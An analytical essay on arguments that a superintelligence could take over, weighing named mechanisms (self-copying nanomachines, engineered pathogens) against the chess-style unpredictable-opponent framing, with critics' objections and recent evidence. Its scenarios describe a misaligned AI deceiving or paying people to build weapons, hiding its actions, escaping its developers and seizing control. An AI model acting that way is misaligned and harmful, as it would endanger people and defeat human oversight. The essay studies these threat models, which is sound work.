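# Naming an AI takeover mechanism or predicting only the outcome: two ways to argue that a superintelligence would win

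## The question "how would it win?" and two ways to answer it

The worry that people might build machines they cannot control is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written by more than 100 experts at the request of governments, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The strongest modern version of the worry is that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, pursuing goals that nobody intended, could take control of the world and keep it.

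People who first hear the claim that a superintelligence would win are likely to ask how. Some speakers respond by naming a technology, such as an engineered virus or microscopic self-copying machines, and describing how an AI could use it. Others decline to name one, pointing out that a spectator can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the player's moves.

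### What the words mean

A *superintelligence* is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning, including engineering and strategy. This also includes persuasion, which people don't always count as intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that most people hear the word as a mark of status, like a second college degree, and so don't see the danger. A superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines systems whose abilities would look nearly magical today but are still subject to physics, chemistry, economics and the limits of computation. Physical impossibility is therefore a fair objection to any story about what a superintelligence would do.

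An AI system is *misaligned*, roughly as Bengio and colleagues use the word, if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that other writers apply the word to a system's goals instead of its behaviour, and that on most definitions even a very slight flaw is enough. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, though this would worry nobody. The argument about a conflict with humanity requires much worse misalignment. Thorstad suggests two forms it could take. The system might give much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

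*Takeover* means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, similarly describes an AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. "Loss of control" is a wider term. Bengio and colleagues apply it wherever AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI systems cause enough disruption. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts lasting dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity, as well as extinction, among the possible results of a permanent loss.

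Because the definition of takeover doesn't depend on whether humans survive, a critic who shows that some weapon would leave a tenth of humanity alive has answered only the claim that everyone would die. The critic still has to answer the claim that the AI would end up in charge.

A *mechanism* is a named physical or social route to an AI takeover, made of steps that must all succeed. For example, the AI might design a weapon, get somebody to build it, and use it before anyone can respond.

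### Why some researchers expect a bid for control

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control: an AI needs the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. "How would it win?" is mostly a question about capability. The usual reason to expect the propensity is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to cure cancer would both do better with more money, more computers, and nobody able to switch them off. As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), this lets us guess some of what an agent will pursue even if we know nothing about its final goals. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), instrumental convergence is the most common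 reason for believing that a misaligned system might disempower humanity. Philosophers dispute it. Thorstad grants that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He gives the example that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but thinks it predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. People who argue about how a superintelligence would win have usually assumed the propensity without entering this dispute.

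### Two answers and the complaint against each

Yudkowsky has given both kinds of answer, so they are better treated as two ways of arguing than as two schools of thought. In *AGI Ruin* he names molecular nanotechnology as the mechanism, meaning proposed machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. In his scenario, an AI tricks or pays people into making the first such machines, and their descendants kill everyone at once. In his TED talk, he instead told the audience that he could not predict exactly how a conflict with a smarter AI would go, for the same reason that he could not predict exactly how one of them would lose a game of chess (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). This second answer is the *unpredictable-opponent framing*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), repeat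 it in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, with the chess program Stockfish as the stronger player.

The typical objection to an argument that names a mechanism is that one of its steps is impossible. Yudkowsky recalls critics of the nanotechnology story who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Nielsen works through a scenario with an engineered virus and imagines a sceptic asking how anyone knows that such a virus can exist. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows for sure. Such objections are often good, because a specialist can check the steps and some may be wrong. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, says that much writing about it is overconfident or has outright holes. He also describes sceptics who look for "minor holes that can justify dismissal" without engaging with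 the best version of the argument. The same debate can have both problems, and a listener without the relevant training will struggle to tell a minor hole from a fatal one.

The complaint against the unpredictable-opponent framing is that it is hand-waving. The listener asked how a superintelligence would win and got an analogy, with no step that a chemist or a security engineer could inspect.

Each detail the speaker adds to sound less vague gives the critic another step to deny, but removing details makes the case vaguer again. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the risk of adding detail in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they call every detail in a story about the future a chance for the story to be wrong.

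They also argue that details that sound believable are not the ones most likely to be true. Somebody who went back to 1925 and accurately described social media, globalisation and obesity would have sounded absurd to people who had mostly never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. On this view, an author has to make a scenario less realistic to make it persuasive. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story would have felt less plausible if events had moved too quickly. This view of the future is reasonable, but it is also rather convenient for someone writing a scenario, since it can excuse almost any weak point a reader finds.

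### Four things a mechanism can be

Whether the objection "that step is impossible" refutes an argument depends on what the speaker was using the mechanism for. The table shows one mechanism, an engineered pathogen, in four roles, with a different claim about it in each.

| Role | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "A misaligned superintelligence will take over by releasing an engineered pathogen." | An impossible step, good evidence that the AI would take another route, or events that turn out otherwise |
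| Existence proof | "At least one way to take over exists, because an engineered pathogen would work." | An impossible step defeats the proof; only the failure of every route shows that no way exists |
| Lower-bound claim | "A superintelligence could manage an engineered pathogen at the very least." | A demonstration that a superintelligence could not manage it |
| Illustration | "Imagine, for instance, that the AI releases an engineered pathogen." | A fault in the general argument that the story illustrates |

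A forecast is the easiest of these to challenge, because a long chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only about a 35% chance of all succeeding. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point without numbers in *One Extinction Scenario*, where they also state that the takeover story in their book isn't a prediction. They come closest to forecasting in the book's final scenes, where an AI rebuilds matter on a cosmic scale. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call that ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". But they are forecasting how far the technology would go, not which devices the AI would use. They mention a scheme for pulling hydrogen out of stars, and proving it unworkable would remove only that example. Refuting the forecast would require showing that a superintelligence's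 technology would stall far short of the physical limits.

Someone who offers a takeover mechanism as an existence proof claims much less about the future but has to justify each step much more rigorously. Suppose somebody claims that 91 is not prime because 3 divides it. The proof is bad, since 3 does not divide 91, but the claim is correct because 7 divides it. In the same way, a critic who breaks one takeover mechanism has refuted one proof but left open whether another route exists. However, mathematicians do not accept a proof with a gap in it, so a takeover mechanism with a step that nobody has shown to work is, strictly, not a proof. None of the published mechanisms meets that standard, so it would be more accurate to call them existence arguments of varying strength.

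Less exotic assumptions can make such an argument stronger. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could still defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. A critic can't dismiss this argument as relying on impossible technology, and has to dispute something more ordinary, such as whether so many AI systems could get the resources or would act together.

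The phrase "lower-bound" comes from Yudkowsky, who calls the nanotechnology story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. The story combines two lower bounds. The first is on the technology, since engineering analyses suggest that molecular machines could do at least certain things. The second is on the AI, which could at least get such machines built and use them. Nobody has observed an AI doing this, so both bounds rest on calculation and judgement, and a critic can attack either one. Objecting that a superintelligence would never do it that way doesn't weaken the argument, because the claim is about what the AI could do, not what it would choose. A critic can weaken the argument by showing that a step breaks the laws of chemistry or needs something that thinking alone cannot supply, such as years of laboratory trials. Even then, the critic has not established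 an upper limit on what the AI could do. The AI might be weaker than the speaker supposed, or it might have another route that is just as good.

A takeover story is hardest to refute when it is offered only as an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the setting of their story, in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers, because it was "plausible and easy to write". They tried to show that Sable had many options and took one of them more or less arbitrarily, and they say their case rests on the general arguments earlier in the book. A critic who finds flaws in Sable's choices therefore hasn't refuted anything they rely on. The story also gives readers little reason to become more confident, even if they find no flaws, beyond showing that its pieces can fit together.

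The authors suggest that ten or a hundred stories, all ending badly, would be more convincing than one. The stories would then be something like evidence, not just illustration, but only if they were a fair sample of possible futures, and an author who already expects ruin is not well placed to choose a fair sample. The authors also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories. In the authors' experience, the optimistic ones tend to assume an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Asking for such stories is the right kind of test, though the authors again judge what counts as unrealistic.

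Much of the frustration in these arguments comes from people changing which kind of claim they are arguing about. A critic may treat an illustration as a forecast, refute one detail and declare the matter closed. A speaker may also switch claims. Suppose a speaker offers nanotechnology as the least a superintelligence could manage, a chemist shows that a step cannot work, and the speaker replies that the AI would simply find something better. The reply may well be right, but it drops the lower-bound claim for the unpredictable-opponent framing, which the speaker then has to defend separately.

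## The nanotechnology mechanism and the attacks on its steps

The nanotechnology story takes up one paragraph of *AGI Ruin*. An AI gets access to the internet and sends genetic sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the molecules. The mixture forms a first-stage factory, which builds nanomachines. These copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere and into people's bodies, and then kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", the least he thinks such an AI could do.

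Critics have said little about the opening steps. Companies already fill orders from strangers, and people already do odd jobs for clients they have never met. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply posted about a week later on the discussion site LessWrong, does mention that commercial suppliers might fail to make a structure far more complex than any they had made before. Nearly all the other attacks target the chemistry and engineering.

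### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. To order proteins that would work as factory parts, the AI would have to predict how each chain would fold. Yudkowsky's early critics doubted this step. In a 2023 comment under the LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, he recalled that in 2008 he had himself thought it was the hardest or least likely step on the way to nanotechnology. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could manage special cases, by choosing proteins that fold in especially predictable ways.

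In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of natural proteins far better than any earlier system. This refuted the old objection, because a program that nobody would call a superintelligence had largely solved a more general problem than the one in Yudkowsky's story. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people who list everything complicated about a physical problem and conclude that no mind could solve it would have ruled out AlphaFold too.

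That is a fair warning against confident claims of impossibility, but it has little bearing on the other steps. *Contra EY* points to the gap between predicting the shape of a simple protein and designing a protein factory without experiments. It notes that AlphaFold, as of 2022, gave one stable shape per protein, although real proteins move, and left out the metals and other small molecules that many proteins need. The second limit is also partly out of date, since AlphaFold 3 (2024) can predict the structures of many proteins together with such molecules, but predicting the shape of a part is still far from building a working machine.

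AlphaFold is the best example of AI making a supposedly impossible step easy, but it relied on a huge amount of earlier laboratory work. Yudkowsky describes its method as "brute statistical force on deep patterns in an existing database". Biologists had spent decades measuring the protein structures in that database, and nobody has a comparable database for artificial molecular machines.

### Whether a molecular factory is possible

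In 2013 a materials scientist complained in the LessWrong post *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") that the way people on the site talked about nanotechnology "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". Unusually for a critic, the scientist was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by "less magical means", such as manipulating people and rigging elections, and thought that adding nanotechnology only made the case look less serious.

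The author had doubts about the physics. Moving individual atoms means overcoming strong bonds, and the equations that describe atoms get much harder to solve as the number of particles grows. The author compared making nanotechnology out of a few bottles of ordinary chemicals to making a chosen LEGO structure by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The author wrote that a superintelligence might be able to do this, but that it wasn't clear it was possible at all.

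The usual answer is that every living cell already contains such factories. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of their book's online supplement. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain *ribosomes*, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. Ribosomes can also produce other materials indirectly. For example, they make the proteins that guide calcium and phosphorus into place to form bone.

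This answers part of the LEGO objection. Shaking the bin can assemble the bricks if each one is shaped to stick only to the right neighbours, which is roughly how many proteins assemble into larger structures. It also means a critic can't claim that the laws of physics forbid self-copying molecular factories.

A biologist who commented under *For FAI* agreed that life is a wonderful example of molecular nanotechnology and took it as a guide to the limits of what artificial systems could do. Living things build from a few dozen standard parts, make errors at every stage, spend a lot of energy maintaining themselves, and do most of their chemistry in water. The biologist expected artificial systems to do some things that life doesn't, but without "atomic-scale precision or arbitrary control over matter". Another commenter quoted a physics professor on grey goo, the imagined swarm of self-copying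 machines that eats the planet: "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Bacteria have existed for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares think bacteria are a poor guide to the limits of nanotechnology because evolution can miss designs that an engineer would find easy. Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to be useful at the time, so a manipulator arm that is useful only once it is complete is very unlikely to evolve. They say that freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules.

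They turn to *Nanosystems* (1992) for an idea of what a better designer could build. In it, Eric Drexler worked out how machines would perform if someone could build them by putting atoms exactly where they were wanted. One design was a gear of about 3,500 atoms. They report that on Drexler's deliberately cautious figures, tiny self-copying factories could double in number every hour. They also describe a 1998 design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, which on paper would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. They accept that Freitas's exact design might not work, but argue that engineers need only one design that does.

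Calculations like these have sometimes been right long before anybody could act on them. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples to suit its case, and the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. Showing that a machine would work if it existed doesn't show how to build the first one, and the nanotechnology story is weakest at this step.

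### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky calls the final machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, reports that he found no scientific literature using the phrase. The earliest use he found was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. Most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but molecular nanotechnology enthusiasts apply it to almost any stiff, strong material.

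There was real research behind the name. *Mechanosynthesis* means building a structure by using mechanical force to hold reactive molecules where they should bond, instead of letting them collide in a liquid or gas. From the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build a diamondoid factory this way. According to titotal, the group planned to demonstrate the basic reaction, use it to assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and then build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish everything except the factory by 2023. As far as titotal could tell, all of the group's listed publications were theoretical or computational.

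He goes through one of them to show the difficulty. The researchers simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, places the pair on a diamond surface, and withdraws. A tool this small has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond, which titotal compares to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away. In the simulations the carbon pair bonded to the surface readily, but pulling the pair back up took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool tipped with germanium failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The tools could also fuse with each other or pull hydrogen off each other, which would make them useless. A later paper claimed that a better simulation showed the germanium tool working every time, but titotal found this hard to believe.

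Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only team in the collaboration that did experiments. He had joined after a 2004 debate in which he called this same reaction "practically near-impossible". He told titotal that his team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Without a clear image, a researcher can't tell whether an atom has landed on the surface. The team moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty thought the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and noted that nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

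titotal guessed that at the current rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He also dug up a prediction from 1999 in which Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. If AlphaFold should make the sceptics humbler, this should do the same for the enthusiasts.

Émile Torres, a well-known critic of the existential risk movement, went much further. titotal reports that Torres cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called the idea "patently ridiculous". titotal's investigation supports only a narrower conclusion, that trying to build this kind of machinery would not currently be an effective plan for an enemy of humanity, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attempt.

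He did think inventing the phrase was a mistake, since anyone who looks it up will find only Yudkowsky and people quoting him. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal thought this was even worse. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the most common bonds in organic chemistry, and ordinary bacteria are full of them.

### New experiments in 2025 and 2026

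One of titotal's points is out of date. He wrote in 2023 that placing even a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies have since done it, although on silicon rather than diamond.

*Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) reported a set of molecules that sit on a silicon surface and, once activated, supply a single carbon atom with two hydrogens as building material. The same researchers followed it in May 2026 with *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample and forms an image from the tiny current between them. The researchers inverted this arrangement by putting a flat piece of silicon on the probe and standing sharp tool molecules on the sample below, so that each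 molecule could act as both a microscope tip and a tool.

Each tool is a diamondoid cage containing germanium. It stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. The researchers remove the iodine, line the tool up with a prepared spot on the silicon, bring the two surfaces together, and pull them apart so that the carbon pair stays on the silicon. The images change when the end of the tool changes, so the researchers can check whether the transfer worked. This is close to what Freitas and Merkle had proposed, and both coauthored the main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. The overview also says the team has formed carbon-carbon bonds through repeated operations.

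Now that a team has placed a carbon pair with a molecular tool, critics have one fewer objection, but they can still say that the rest of the plan is missing. The team worked at about −269°C, and the May paper had not been peer reviewed when Future Timeline (2026) covered it. The old worry about tools that won't let go also remains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a companion paper from June, explains that pressing a tool to the surface and withdrawing it can either leave the carbon behind or pull a silicon atom away. An engineer might want both reactions, but would need to control which one happens. A microscope that places a few atoms is also very far from a machine that can gather its own materials and copy itself.

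The work also took a long time. Damian Allis, a coauthor, said on social media that he had been working on the theory for more than 22 years. A superintelligence might have finished much sooner, or it might have spent most of those years waiting for someone to build the equipment.

### Getting from proteins to diamond

The new experiments also use a different method from the one in Yudkowsky's story, where the AI starts with proteins in a beaker and has to get them to build machines out of something much stiffer. titotal doubts that a tool would work any better when held by a "wiggly biologically based bot" than on a computer-controlled probe, and asks how the bot would stop two tools from sticking together. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already steer other materials into place in bone and wood. They think genes could "almost certainly" produce tiny devices that manipulate individual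 atoms. But growing bone is very different from placing single atoms on demand, and the step from proteins to such devices looks like the least supported in the chain.

Much of the public argument about this step concerns a metaphor. Yudkowsky likes to say that proteins are held together by static cling, while his proposed machines would have bonds like those in diamond. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal objected that the backbone of every protein consists of strong covalent bonds. Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, as with steel beams joined by Scotch tape. A protein engineer in the discussion called the static-cling line "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but a pretty good analogy.

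A more important problem than the wording is that molecular machines need more than strength, even if stronger ones are possible. titotal points out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, can do impressive things because they are soft and flexible. Strong bonds also make it harder for a machine to release a part after placing it. He claims that Yudkowsky exaggerates the advantage of diamond machines over biology, not that such machines are impossible.

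### How many experiments would it take?

The objection that has held up best is that a superintelligence would need experiments to learn how a molecular factory's parts behave in the real world. This objection holds even if we grant nearly everything else, including that such factories are possible and that a superintelligence could eventually design one.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* makes this case most fully. An engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it. No catalogue of tested parts exists for nanomachines. The AI couldn't make up for this by simulating everything, because nobody can apply even known physical laws exactly to a large system. Models use approximations, which people check with experiments. The AI would therefore need good laboratories and detailed reports of what went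 wrong, and for now humans would have to provide both. The post argues that people who wanted to delay this step by years could probably do so, but it doesn't conclude that an AI could never build nanobots.

*Contra EY* estimates the delay from the history of earlier inventions, and predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship. I don't think these cases support such a precise figure, because inventors in those years were also short of money, customers and good ideas.

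 The inventors also had to do their own thinking at human speed, which is the part an AI would accelerate.

titotal describes the problem as a dilemma. If the AI employs people in a laboratory, the work goes at human speed, with parts to order, samples to prepare and contamination to track down. If it wants to do without the people, it needs a specialised automated laboratory, and people would have to build that first.

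Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour.

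They think the shop is less of a bottleneck than it looks, because extra thinking can replace some of the tests. A clever enough researcher might find the answer in old data, think of a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. A commenter under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* adds that approximate simulations are already quite good, and that the AI would need the most compute-intensive ones only for its basic building blocks.

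Their historical examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. This shows how much better methods can help, but the project still took thirteen years. They also argue that careful physicists could have accepted Einstein's theory of gravity before the 1919 eclipse observations, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. But in that case one elegant theory fit data that astronomers already had, while a nanofactory would depend on many messy details that nobody has measured.

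Yudkowsky himself accepts in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could afford a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology, and he concludes that an AI able to build it must generalise far beyond its training. The story therefore depends on an AI getting a very complicated physical system right after few attempts. A superintelligence might do this, but AlphaFold isn't evidence that it could.

Even people who have long thought about whether a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology end up guessing. In the comments on titotal's post, one commenter estimated that a million superintelligences working for a few years would have about a 50% chance of building some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of building one made of diamondoid. titotal agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences could probably build something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria,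 but he didn't believe that a million of them could do it in a year with the resources on Earth. The commenter admitted to making up the 50% figure and suspected that titotal was guessing too.

The commenter also imagined superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them, rather than one AI with an email account. titotal asked why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology at all. The more laboratories and loyal staff the AI needs before it can build its weapon, the less the weapon explains how the AI got power.

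Epoch AI suggests replacing some of the guessing with estimates for specific technologies. Researchers could state how many AIs there are, how capable they are and what equipment they can use, then estimate how long the AIs would take to develop the technology. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. The only public analysis of this kind that Epoch AI knew of was about energy production.

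Until somebody does this for nanotechnology, the need for experiments remains a strong objection to a quick and secret takeover by this route, but a much weaker one to the claim that a superintelligence could build such machines eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a superintelligence would probably find some technology at least as powerful, but they say this guess "isn't critical to the argument" of their book, and they kept atomically precise manufacturing out of the book's takeover story.

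## The engineered-pathogen mechanism and the attacks on its steps

People who want to name a mechanism without arguing about diamond machinery often choose a pandemic. Few people doubt that pathogens exist, copy themselves and kill people, and most adults remember how quickly COVID-19 spread around the world. One LessWrong commenter who tried both stories on fewer than ten people found that a pandemic came across as "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares also include a pandemic in their Sable story.

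In this scenario, the AI designs a pathogen, gets somebody to produce it, arranges its release, and relies on it spreading faster than people can respond. Something has to keep the AI's computers running after the people who maintained them have died. People who describe the scenario tend to leave this last step out. They also keep the biology vague, because a recipe detailed enough to convince a virologist would be too dangerous to publish.

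The early steps of the pathogen mechanism look much sounder than their counterparts in the nanotechnology story, but the last step looks less sound. Yudkowsky's nanomachines, if they worked, could kill people and also build whatever the AI needed afterwards, whereas a virus can only kill people.

### Would a pandemic kill everyone?

The obvious objection to the engineered-pathogen mechanism is that a new plague would leave most people alive, as past ones have. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this objection in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They held this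 hypothesis themselves and tried to disprove it.

They asked how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being. The collapse of civilisation alone didn't count. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to try.

Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. They were more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening,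 because the AI would have to reach them some other way.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report itself, which is more cautious. The researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". The scenario that came closest to refuting their hypothesis was deliberately manufacturing gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, although they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. They also considered combined attacks. A pathogen could be much less lethal if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors, so the arithmetic about 800,000 people applies only to an attack that relies on disease alone.

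Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating without human support.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study had set the wrong threshold, since conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

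The ratio is misleading, because the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that stayed to enforce the surrender. An AI that released a disease but had no soldiers or police could not enforce a surrender that way. But the Observatory is right that RAND studied extinction rather than takeover, and an AI that had already taken over could kill the survivors later.

The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. A commenter under the post asked why the reply didn't then offer a method of its own.

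### Skilled hands

Somebody has to do laboratory work to turn a pathogen's design into a real pathogen, and much of the skill this takes is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI risk, records a strong version of this objection. On this view, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) add nothing meaningful to what anyone can already look up, and making a weapon takes real-world expertise that AI cannot supply.

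*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

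Four people with the language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all. The clearest sign of a benefit was that people with the models tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Both groups nonetheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

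This is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. AI models have improved since then, and their developers' assessments have become less reassuring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised experts whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise need for novel weapons.

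In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 a month earlier, with less confidence. *Claude Fable 5*, the card that covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, points out that this decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run, which are slow and expensive to repeat for each new model.

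These assessments don't contradict the trial. Anthropic can treat a model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, without anyone having seen a beginner make a weapon, and the models it assessed came out about a year after those in the trial. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND plan for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Harvard's Belfer Center similarly says that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment still holds attackers back, but less than it used to.

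All of this evidence is about people using an AI, mostly people who lack the skills. A superintelligence with money could instead hire trained people to help it take over, so long as it could deceive them about the purpose of the work. The skill objection is therefore much weaker against this scenario than against a lone terrorist using a chatbot.

The need for experiments is a better objection here, as it was with nanotechnology. An AI would have to know that a new pathogen behaved as intended in humans before relying entirely on it. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows for sure whether a suitable virus can exist, and this applies to the AI too. Unlike with diamond factories, though, the AI could at least start from something that already works, because nature has produced many pathogens.

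### Who keeps the machines running?

If the pathogen worked, the people who run power stations, replace failed computer parts and deliver fuel would be dead or in hiding. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, RAND's researchers conclude that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* records a further argument that if superintelligence arrives before machines that can sustain themselves, an AI that wrecked civilisation would stop running, and some humans would outlive it.

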